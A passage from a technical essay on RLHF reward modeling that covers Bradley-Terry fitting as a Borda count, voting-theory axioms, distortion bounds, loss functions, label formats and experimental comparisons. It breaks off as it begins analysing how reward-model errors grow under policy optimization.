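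$$\sum_{a<b} \big[w_{ab} \log \sigma(\hat r_a - \hat r_b) + w_{ba} \log \sigma(\hat r_b - \hat r_a)\big].$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$. If we raise $\hat r_a$ slightly, each win over $b$ therefore contributes $1 - \sigma(\hat r_a - \hat r_b)$ to the derivative and each loss contributes $-\sigma(\hat r_a - \hat r_b)$. At the maximum these contributions sum to zero, which gives

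$$\sum_{b \ne a} w_{ab} = \sum_{b \ne a} n_{ab}\, \sigma(\hat r_a - \hat r_b).$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that $a$ won, and the right side is the number the fitted model predicts. The fit has to match this total for every response, which is how it could reproduce the essays' total wins while getting every pair wrong. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Ernst Zermelo found this condition in 1929, more than two decades before Bradley and Terry's paper.

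Now suppose there are $m$ responses and annotators judge every pair equally often. Dividing by the number of comparisons per pair turns the left side into $(m-1)B(a)$, where $B(a)$ is the Borda score, the share of its comparisons that $a$ wins. Add $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides, as if $a$ had also tied with itself. The condition becomes

$$(m-1)B(a) + \tfrac12 = f(\hat r_a), \qquad f(t) = \sum_{b} \sigma(t - \hat r_b),$$

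where the sum in $f$ runs over all $m$ responses. The function $f$ is the same for every response and always increases, so $\hat r_a > \hat r_b$ exactly when $B(a) > B(b)$. $\blacksquare$

Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule. The proof of this needs no assumption about how people choose, but it does assume that the fit can set each response's score freely, which a neural network can do only approximately.

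The Borda score also shows why the strength of people's preferences is lost. If everyone always picks the response they like more, a response's Borda score is the share of other responses that each person ranks below it, averaged over people. Someone who already ranks a response last can't lower its score further by disliking it more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response (apart from some unusual distributions). Deviations caused by carelessness might meet that condition, but those of a minority with a strong stake in one answer don't, because they are concentrated on that answer.

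### A near-copy can change the winner

Because a Borda score averages over opponents, it depends on which opponents the developer includes. Suppose a prompt has a direct answer and a cautious answer. Sixty percent of annotators prefer the direct answer, so its fitted reward is 0.41 higher. The developer then adds a copy of the cautious answer with a typo. Everyone prefers the original to the copy, and nobody changes their mind about the two original answers. The table gives the share of annotators who choose the row's answer over the column's.

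| | Direct | Cautious | Copy with typo | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| Copy with typo | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

The cautious answer now leads by 0.31 because, like the first essay earlier, it gains from comparisons with its damaged copy. This time, those comparisons reverse the ranking of the two original answers, even though the copy gave annotators no new information about caution or directness.

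This can happen even when the majority and the average agree. Suppose the 60% value the three answers at 10, 1 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. The direct answer has the highest average utility, 6 against 1.4 for the cautious one. In all three pairs the majority prefers the answer with the higher average, yet the fit still puts the cautious answer first.

How often each answer appears in the data also matters. If the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently and includes the copy less than half as often as each of the other answers, the direct answer ranks first again. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and a model's score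 can depend on which models it is compared with.

Language models tend to produce many near-copies, repeating the same few answers in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors, which gives a response less weight when there are many others like it. They prove that adding a near-copy then barely changes the rewards, if choice probabilities vary smoothly with the text. A typo that everybody notices violates that condition. If the two cautious versions split one share of the weight, the clean one still leads, though by only 0.11. The weights also depend on the measure of similarity, which the developer has to choose.

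Some defend Borda's behaviour because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it favours responses that are widely acceptable over those that a narrow majority loves and everyone else rejects. Critics reply that this rewards bland answers. In the example, everyone ranks the cautious answer first or second, while 40% rank the direct one last.

The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% who prefer the direct answer claimed to prefer the copy with the typo to the original cautious answer, the cautious answer's Borda score would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and the direct answer would win.

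### The voting axioms that the fit breaks

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, offers several tests for a rule of this kind. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider four:

- Pareto optimality, also called unanimity: if every available judgment favours $a$ over $b$, then $a$ must rank above $b$.
- Majority consistency: if more than half of people rank a response first, it must come first.
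- Condorcet consistency: if a response beats each of the others by a majority, it must come first.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking, the rule must return that ranking.

The pooled ranking of the three answers violates every axiom except unanimity. The direct answer is the favourite of 60% of people, so it beats each rival by a majority, but it comes second in the pooled ranking.

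Even when everyone prefers one response to another, a reward model can score the two the wrong way round if it can't score each response independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof of this for rewards that are a linear function of fixed features of the text. As a crude example, suppose the only feature is length, and everyone ranks a thorough 300-word answer first, a short 100-word answer second, and a padded 110-word version of the short answer last. The longer answer is preferred in both comparisons that involve the thorough answer, and these outweigh the third, so the fitted model rewards length and scores the padded version above the short one. A large neural network has many more features, but it still has to use the same parameters for every response.

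Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if its reward models break such basic axioms. They observe that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Each recorded choice probability is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is the number of opponents it beat. A response that beat all its opponents must therefore come first, and if the labels form a ranking, the win counts reproduce it.

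For datasets with several labels per pair, one proposal is that the developer take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the result. The fitted reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

| Axiom | All individual choices, free scores | One label per pair | Majority vote per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Holds | Fails | Holds |
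| Majority consistency | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Condorcet consistency | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Pairwise majority consistency | Fails | Holds | Holds |

(The majority-vote results assume that every annotator ranks all the responses. With one label per pair, unanimity fails because the labels can form a cycle. The fit then gives all three responses the same reward, although the only label on each pair has a clear winner.)

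The one-label result is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is a single annotator's choice. Suppose a different random annotator labels each pair of the three answers. The direct answer wins both its comparisons, and so comes first, with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The cautious answer comes first with probability 0.40, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. The fit always satisfies the Condorcet axiom for the recorded labels, but it usually doesn't put the population's favourite first.

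A real reward model also learns from thousands of prompts. If many of them involve similar choices between direct and cautious answers, and the model can't distinguish those choices, it learns the average of their labels, which restores the intermediate probabilities and the Borda order. The theorem therefore explains why a fit to one prompt's labels agrees with those labels, but it is much weaker evidence about what the finished model does when the public is divided.

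Majority voting would put the direct answer first here, but it treats a 51% majority like a unanimous one. In the Pell Grant case it would suppress the information, just as the ordinary fit does. The majority axioms depend only on which response more people prefer, so they don't help a developer who wants to do the most good on average.

### How much average utility pooling can cost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage for a developer with that aim. They assume that person $i$ gets a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 from response $y$, and chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa[u_i(a) - u_i(b)])$. The choice sharpness $\kappa$ is the same for everyone. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio

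$$\sup_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{highest average utility any allowed policy achieves}}{\text{average utility of the policy the method returns}}.$$

A distortion of 2 means that for some population the method achieves only half of the best possible average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

They prove that if each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

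$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is close to $\kappa/2$ when $\kappa$ is large. Nash learning, which trains a policy directly on choice probabilities and which a later section explains, achieves exactly this bound. Reward-based training without a KL penalty picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most $D(\kappa)^2$. For large $\kappa$ it is also at least about $\kappa$, roughly twice the best possible.

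| κ | Choice probability at the largest possible gap | Lowest possible distortion | Upper limit for reward-based training, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 5.0 | 25 |

A value of 5 or more seems realistic if people almost never choose their least favourite response over their favourite.

Some loss is unavoidable because populations with very different needs can produce identical comparisons. Suppose $\kappa = 5$ and one fifth of people get a utility of 1 from response $a$ and 0 from any other. Everyone else gets 0 from $a$ and 0.1 from each of the others. When people compare $a$ with another response, the minority chooses $a$ 99% of the time, and the majority chooses it 38% of the time because their preference is so weak. Response $a$ therefore wins about $0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.38 = 50\%$ of its comparisons. Every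 other pair is also evenly split, so no method can tell from the data which response is $a$, even though its average utility is 0.20 and the average for each of the others is 0.08.

Reward-based training does much worse once a KL limit keeps the policy near the reference policy. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with $\kappa$, and can be unbounded even for a fixed $\kappa$ if the developer doesn't choose the two members of each pair independently. Nash learning keeps the bound $D(\kappa)$ in all these settings.

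The following numbers adapt the construction that Gölz and colleagues use to prove the exponential result. Let $\kappa = 10$ and consider three responses:

| Response | Utility to 999 people | Utility to 1 person | Average utility | Share of comparisons won against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.06% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.10% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | – |

If nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, the fit ranks $b$ above $a$, because $b$ does slightly better against $c$. Suppose the reference policy produces $a$ and $b$ equally often and almost never produces $c$. The KL limit allows training to move all the probability from $a$ to $b$ or the reverse, but not to make $c$ common. Training therefore moves the probability to $b$, and average utility is about 100 times lower than it could have been.

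This requires the developer to sample $c$ about 1,100 times as often as either $a$ or $b$, even though the reference policy practically never writes it. If the reference policy wrote $c$ even once in 500 million responses, the same KL limit would let the trained policy write it about 3% of the time, and the loss would shrink to a factor of about two.

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when annotators compare responses drawn from the reference policy itself. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues take up that question and conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy, and is not a basic property of RLHF. Unlike the earlier result, theirs assumes that the learned rewards are clipped, which limits how extreme a score can get, and that the mismatch is limited.

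*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* measures the mismatch by a number $B$, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. If neither is ever more than 20 times the other, $B$ is about 3. For KL strengths the paper calls representative, distortion grows in proportion to $\kappa B$, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, it grows only in proportion to $\kappa$, the best possible rate apart from a constant factor. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

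The two papers are therefore compatible. A developer who collects comparisons on samples from the model about to be trained is close to the favourable case, but one who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses, or selects unusual pairs for annotation, may not be. The unavoidable loss remains even in the favourable case, and at $\kappa = 10$ the worst population gets at most a fifth of the achievable average utility. But these are worst-case results, and neither paper establishes how close real populations come to them.

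### What unlabeled choices leave out

The 57% share for A in the earlier example could also come from a population in which everyone has a gap of +0.29. The average gap would then be +0.29 instead of −1.4, but the pooled comparisons would look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm given only unlabeled comparisons, however many, can always recover the order of average utilities.

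The same problem affects developers who care about fairness as well as the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. A developer might prefer the first because nobody does badly. But with only one comparison per person, the developer can't tell which response is which, just as they couldn't tell unsure annotators from two groups with firm, opposing preferences.

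If the data don't record who made each choice, the developer also can't tell whether the same people are in the minority every time. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer direct answers on medical questions and 60% prefer them on legal questions. If the same people make up both majorities, a policy that always answers directly disappoints 40% of annotators on both topics. If the two preferences are independent, it disappoints only 16% on both.

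Linking choices made by the same person recovers some of this. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the mix of types in a population, if utilities depend on features of the responses in certain ways. They also mention asking people to pick the best of three responses, and measuring how long they take to answer, which can indicate how strongly they feel. With two or more comparisons per person, a method that uses the links between them might also do better than $D(\kappa)$, the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues, though Borda and Nash learning don't. Storing an anonymous annotator number with each choice preserves these links and takes little extra work.

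Without such numbers, a developer can look for signs of hidden context by making further assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. One version is Thurstone's model with a separate standard deviation for each response. The method estimates how much of the variation in utility comes from the responses themselves. On the Anthropic data, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two together, so the method detected the mixture without being given labels for the criterion.

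The researchers also tried scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalizes responses that some annotators or criteria would rate very badly. In the version of the method with a finite scale of utilities, this reduced the share of jailbreaks in which the harmful response scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The corresponding figures for the ordinary combined model were 25.1% and 68.2%.

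These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the method assumes that the utilities of different responses vary independently, and those of the essays and their copies did not. The method also counts random mistakes as hidden context, so a large spread may mean that people disagree about a response or just that they find it hard to judge.

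## Fitting the reward model

Fitting trains a network on the recorded choices so that it can score any response, including ones no annotator has seen. The loss function, network and stopping point that developers select affect the sizes of the reward gaps as well as the ranking.

### The loss and the scalar head

Suppose annotators chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, and write $z = \hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)$ for the learned reward gap. The Bradley-Terry model gives that choice a probability of $\sigma(z)$. Maximizing the likelihood of all $n$ recorded choices is the same as minimizing the logistic loss

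$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(z_i).$$

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) describes the usual network. A language model reads the prompt and the response, and a linear layer (the scalar head) converts the model's final-layer representation of the end-of-response token into one number. If $f(x,y)$ is that representation, a list of several thousand features, then $\hat r(x,y) = w \cdot f(x,y)$, where $w$ holds the head's weights. Training usually adjusts $w$ and the language model together. As before, the zero point of $\hat r$ is arbitrary.

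For one comparison, gradient descent moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\, \hat r(x,y^+) - \nabla_\theta\, \hat r(x,y^-)\big].$$

Each gradient step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor that scales the step is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.1 when the chosen response leads by 2.2, and 0.9 when it trails by 2.2. The largest updates therefore come from comparisons the model gets wrong, including any that annotators mislabelled.

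### Why one comparison per response can be enough

Sun and colleagues point out that reward models are fitted to little data compared with other applications of the Bradley-Terry model. Chatbot Arena ranked 130 language models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset has $N$ responses but only $N/2$ comparisons, because each response appears once. Estimating a separate score for each response takes on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, about as many as a sorting algorithm needs when every comparison is correct. A dataset of 20,000 responses would therefore need roughly 200,000 comparisons, but would typically have 10,000.

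Fitting can still work because the network computes all scores from shared weights. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs one response cites a source and the other doesn't, and annotators choose the response with the source 800 times. A model whose only feature is "cites a source" learns a weight of $\ln(800/200) = 1.39$, with a standard error of about 0.08. Each pair has a single label, but all 1,000 labels help estimate the same weight, which also applies to new responses. Like the earlier model that used only length, this model can score responses only on qualities its features represent.

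Sun and colleagues prove that a network can learn the right gaps in this way. As the number of comparisons grows, its predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones, and over most of the feature space its reward gaps approach the true gaps. They measure the error by a KL divergence with a cap, so that a few wildly overconfident predictions can't make it infinite. The proof assumes that:

- people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model;
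- the true reward is a smooth function of features that are fixed in advance;
- few comparisons have choice probabilities close to 0 or 1;
- the network is sparse with bounded weights, and training gets close to the best possible fit.

The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of features. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks as $n^{-k/(k+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features, and $k$ grows with the smoothness of the reward and the rarity of lopsided comparisons. If $k = 4$ and $d = 4$, four times as much data halves the bound. With 2,048 features, a typical number for a small language model, halving it would take about $2^{513}$ times as much data. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit of infinite data, but not why tens of thousands of comparisons are often enough. Presumably this is because a pretrained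 model already represents the qualities people care about along relatively few directions.

The bound on the reward gaps is also loosest for lopsided pairs, which agrees with the earlier point that close pairs are more informative.

### Gaps without an upper limit

If a response wins 9 comparisons in 10 against another, the Bradley-Terry reward gap between them is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If it wins 99 in 100, the gap is about 4.6. If every label favours the same response, as always happens when a pair has only one label, no finite gap minimises the loss, because $-\log\sigma(z)$ keeps falling as the gap $z$ increases.

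The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing one response rather than another by $e^{z/\beta}$, where $z$ is the reward gap between them and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. When the gap equals the log-odds that the first response is chosen over the second, this factor is the choice odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the policy's odds by $e^{22}$, or about 3.6 billion.

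Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) turn this into a general objection in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If people always prefer $y$ to $y'$, the fitted reward gap is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces $y'$, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty weakens as preferences become more certain, and has no effect on this pair when the preference is absolute. The log-odds scale also creates strange incentives when preferences are less than certain. Raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to its reward, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%.

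Small samples make the problem worse, because a few annotators can all agree even when the population is divided. If 80% of people prefer $y$, three random annotators will all choose it about half the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the argument to ordinary datasets with two responses per prompt and concludes that the policy overfits regardless of the KL penalty.

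Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also supply the main reply. In practice, the reward model underfits and never reaches the infinite gaps that would minimize its loss. They argue that this underfitting is crucial for keeping the policy near the reference policy. It is missing from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Calandriello and colleagues report the same concern, that DPO may converge to a policy that always gives the same response. (The alternative loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose belongs with the methods that abandon the scalar.)

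Three things keep the gaps finite. Similar pairs with opposite labels push the same weights in opposite directions, as the 200 dissenting choices did in the example with sources. Weight decay penalizes large parameters. The updates also shrink as the gap grows. If gradient descent acted directly on one gap, reaching 4.6 would take about ten times as long as reaching 2.2, and reaching 6.9 would take about ten times as long as reaching 4.6.

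Finite gaps can still be far too large. Llama-3.1-70B, which Wang and colleagues used, has 8,192 features in its final layer, more than the 6,766 comparisons in their training set. Unless some comparisons are redundant, the scalar head alone could fit every label, leaving only weight decay or early stopping to limit the gaps.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a small Gemma model on 32,768 binary labels, using a larger reward model as the annotator. The trained model ranked 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but it was so overconfident that its average log loss was 6.5, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% on every pair. The loss on a pair exceeds the size of the gap between its two rewards by at most 0.69, so the average gap was at least 5.8. A gap of 5.8 corresponds to a 99.7% probability that the annotator chooses the higher-scored response.

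The KL penalty therefore still matters with a real network, as the reply says. However, when each pair has one label, the size of a reward gap depends partly on how long the developer trained the reward model and how heavily they penalized large weights. Two developers with the same data can get similar rankings but very different gaps, and would need different values of $\beta$ to get similar policies.

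### Other losses and richer labels

Developers have several alternatives to the plain logistic loss, which also change the scale of the scores. The table shows what a reward model would learn about two responses under each loss if 90% of annotators chose the first and the model could set both scores freely.

| Method | What it minimizes | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | 2.2 |
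| Plain classification | Errors in labelling each response "chosen" or "rejected" | 4.4 |
| Margin of 1 | $-\log\sigma(z-1)$ | 3.1 |
| Label smoothing of 10% | Logistic loss, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 1 and 0 | 1.5 |
| Regression on ratings | Squared error of each predicted rating | Difference in average rating |

**Plain classification** treats each response separately. Sun and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, and use the log-odds of winning as its reward. Any standard classifier works, including decision trees. If each response's score can be set freely, the result is the log-odds of the Borda score, so the method ranks responses as Bradley-Terry does when every pair gets equally many comparisons. In the earlier example with a direct answer, a cautious answer and a copy with a typo, the cautious answer still comes first, with a lead of 0.44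 instead of 0.31. Switching to classification therefore doesn't change how disagreements are resolved.

**Regression** needs ratings instead of comparisons. A model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 usually gives scores in that range, so a developer can set a threshold such as 3 for "mostly helpful". Wang and colleagues contrast this with their best Bradley-Terry model, whose scores on a benchmark's responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

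**Margins** use annotators' judgments of how much better one response is. Setting a larger margin for "much better" than for "slightly better" trains the model to put a larger gap between the two rewards. Wang and colleagues instead propose a scaled loss, $-m\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the preferred response's reward minus the other's, and a judgment of strength $m$ counts $m$ times. The scaling can change which response gets the higher reward. If 70% of annotators find $a$ slightly better ($m=1$) and 30% find $b$ much better ($m=3$), the plain loss puts $a$ ahead by 0.85 and the scaled loss puts $b$ ahead by 0.25. The scaled loss thus gives more weight to a minority's strong preference, provided that annotators use "much better" in the same way.

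In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) asked which of two preferences was stronger and used the weaker pair's current reward gap as the margin for the stronger pair. They capped the margins because unlimited ones made training unstable. They tested this with DPO, using scores from language models to decide which preference was stronger. When every pair appeared equally often as the stronger one, ranking accuracy was about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline. Drawing the pairs at random lowered accuracy but made the learned gaps track the true differences better, so there was a partial trade-off between the two.

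**Ties and graded labels** fit into the logistic loss if each label becomes a number $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$-q\log\sigma(z) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-z).$$

$z$ is the first response's reward minus the second's, whichever the annotator preferred. The loss is lowest at $z = \ln[q/(1-q)]$, which is 0 for a tie ($q=0.5$) and about 1.1 for $q = 0.75$. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. The method then assumes only that labels average out to the population's choice probability.

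They tested this by generating labels of different precision from a larger reward model's probabilities, then measuring ranking accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark whose prompts differ from the training data:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

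On held-out data from the original dataset, the differences were half a percentage point or less. The simulated labels satisfied the averaging assumption by construction, so a developer could hope for these gains from well-calibrated people.

Including ties in the training data had little consistent effect on accuracy but greatly reduced the reward gaps. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the Gemma model's log loss fell from 6.5 to 0.60, and the Llama model's fell from 1.04 to 0.33. A developer who discards ties loses the labels that do most to stop the gaps from growing.

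One version of the Bradley-Terry model adds a parameter so that it can assign a probability to ties. In the earlier case with 60 votes for $a$, 20 for $b$ and 20 ties, this version gives a gap of 0.90, close to the 0.85 from counting each tie as half a win. Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the extra parameter unnecessary because a reward model doesn't have to predict ties, and the small difference supports their view in this case.

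**Label smoothing** applies the same loss with a fixed $q$, such as 0.9, for every chosen response. The loss then never pushes a gap above 2.2, even after a unanimous vote. The drawback is that smoothing shrinks real differences too, as the 1.5 in the table shows. Label smoothing is easy to confuse with Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, but that assumption has the opposite effect. If some of the dissenting choices are random, the true preference must be stronger than the votes suggest, and the gap for a 90% majority rises to 2.8.

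### What the large comparisons found

Sun and colleagues compared logistic and classification losses in more than 12,000 training runs. They used six base models, the helpful and harmless halves of Anthropic's data, and between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons. Existing reward models, rather than people, labeled the comparisons, with error rates from 5% to 38%. They trained small networks and decision trees on fixed features, used each to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the chosen response with the reward model that had labeled the data.

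Classification generally did better than the logistic loss, and its advantage grew as the labels got noisier. The logistic loss did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Classification's advantage at noise levels common among people is surprising, because the simulated errors followed a logistic curve, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The test can't show whether either method learned the right differences in reward between responses, because picking the best of 500 depends only on how the rewards rank them.

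In the same experiments, comparisons between responses to different prompts worked better than same-prompt comparisons, especially when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. Cross-prompt pairs tend to differ more in quality, which makes them easier to judge. In the paper's Gaussian model, annotators who label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly would label 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly if average quality varied as much between prompts as response quality varies within a prompt. However, a simulated annotator has a score for every response, while a person may have no idea whether a good recipe is better than a good legal answer.

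*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares loss functions for training reward models on human labels. Annotators rated each response and also compared it with another response to the same prompt, so the regression and Bradley-Terry models could learn from the same texts. Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest judgments, then dropped pairs whose judgments varied widely or whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, as measured by a weighted kappa. They trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and measured ranking accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over four categories.

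| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Logistic | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistic with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled logistic | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The benchmark has 2,985 tasks, so each score has a sampling error of at least half a point, and the gap between regression and the scaled loss is weak evidence that either is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in them. Combining ratings and preferences gave the best results, probably because they record different things. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

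Later work supports the combination. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) jointly trained a comparison head and a rating head on shared features. They used the scores for best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning on prompts unlike the training data, and judged the results with a larger reward model. The joint model beat the averaged scores of two separately trained models. Its comparison head alone did about as well as both heads together, which suggests the ratings helped mainly by improving the shared features.

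The case for replacing the scalar output with a distribution over ratings is less clear. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an average of 68.5 on three benchmarks for its 32-billion-parameter model, against 64.3 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. But the two started from different language models, and the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on two of the benchmarks. Its lower average comes entirely from the third, where it scored 57.9 against 75.6.

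### When the order of rewards is enough

Sun and colleagues defend classification partly by arguing that a reward model needs to recover the true reward only up to an increasing transformation, because the optimization result will be the same. This is correct for best-of-$n$ selection.

A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still lead to the wrong policy in KL-penalized training. Suppose the reference policy writes three responses equally often, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 0.5$. The optimal policy writes the best response 87% of the time and the middle one 12% of the time. Now suppose the learned rewards are 0, 1.9 and 2. The order is the same, but the optimal policy for these rewards writes the best response only 54% of the time and the middle one 45% of the time.

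Order is also insufficient whenever rewards are averaged over prompts, as they are in the training objective. A policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves one answer may harm another. Suppose a developer must choose between a terse style and a long one:

| | True reward, terse | True reward, long | Square root, terse | Square root, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
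| Prompt 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Average | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.09 | 1.21 |

Taking square roots preserves the order of all four rewards, yet it reverses the choice of style.

A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore check the reward gaps as well as the ranking. Among held-out pairs with a learned gap near 2.2, annotators should have chosen the higher-scoring response about 90% of the time. If they chose it only 75% of the time, the true gap is about 1.1. If the learned gaps are twice too large throughout, doubling $\beta$ corrects the policy exactly. But no value of $\beta$ can correct uneven errors, such as learned rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2 for responses whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

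## How reward errors grow when a policy is optimized

Training makes the policy write high-scoring responses more often, including those that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Let $r$ be the true reward, meaning the quality the developer wants to maximize, and let $\Delta = \hat r - r$ be the error in the reward model's score $\hat r$. The damage from an error depends on how often the policy writes the misscored response, so the same reward model can be harmless for one policy and very damaging for another.

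The growth of reward errors is clearest in policies that exactly maximize an objective, because the result doesn't depend on the learning algorithm or on when training stops. The two that matter in practice are the closed-form optimum under a KL penalty and best-of-$n$ sampling.

### Where the errors come from

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) attributes reward errors to insufficient data, human biases and other factors. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun adds distribution shift, which occurs when the policy writes responses unlike those the annotators compared.

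| Source | Example | Do more comparisons of the same kind help? | Do held-out comparisons reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Three annotators agree by chance on a divisive answer | Yes | Yes |
| Misspecification | No scores reproduce the choices among the four cars | No | Yes, if the developer checks predicted probabilities |
| Biased labels | A judge takes an empty log as a sign of success | No | No, because the held-out labels have the same bias |
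| Unfamiliar responses | The policy adopts a style that no annotator saw | No | No, because the style is missing there too |

A reward model trained on too little data overrates some responses and underrates others, and choosing the highest-scoring response favors the overrated ones. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring response is then overrated by about 1.25 on average. This does no harm when the responses are equally good, but it does when the overrated response is worse than the others.

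### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose the error is never larger than $e$ in either direction. Let $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ be the average true reward of a policy, $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest true reward, and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest learned reward. Adding and subtracting the learned rewards of both policies gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r - \hat r]}_{\le\, e} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r]}_{\le\, e} \;\le\; 2e.$$

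The middle term can't be positive because $\hat\pi$ maximizes the learned reward. The argument works for any set of allowed policies, as long as both maximizers come from the same set. With a KL penalty, the same steps show that the penalized objective under the true reward is at most $2e$ below its maximum. The bound can't be improved. If two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0 and the learned reward is 0.5 for both, then $e = 0.5$ and a policy that always picks the worse response loses 1, which equals $2e$.

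The bound is reassuring only if a developer can establish $e$, the largest error on any possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, but comparisons provide evidence only about typical errors on responses like those the annotators saw.

### When the error is small only on average

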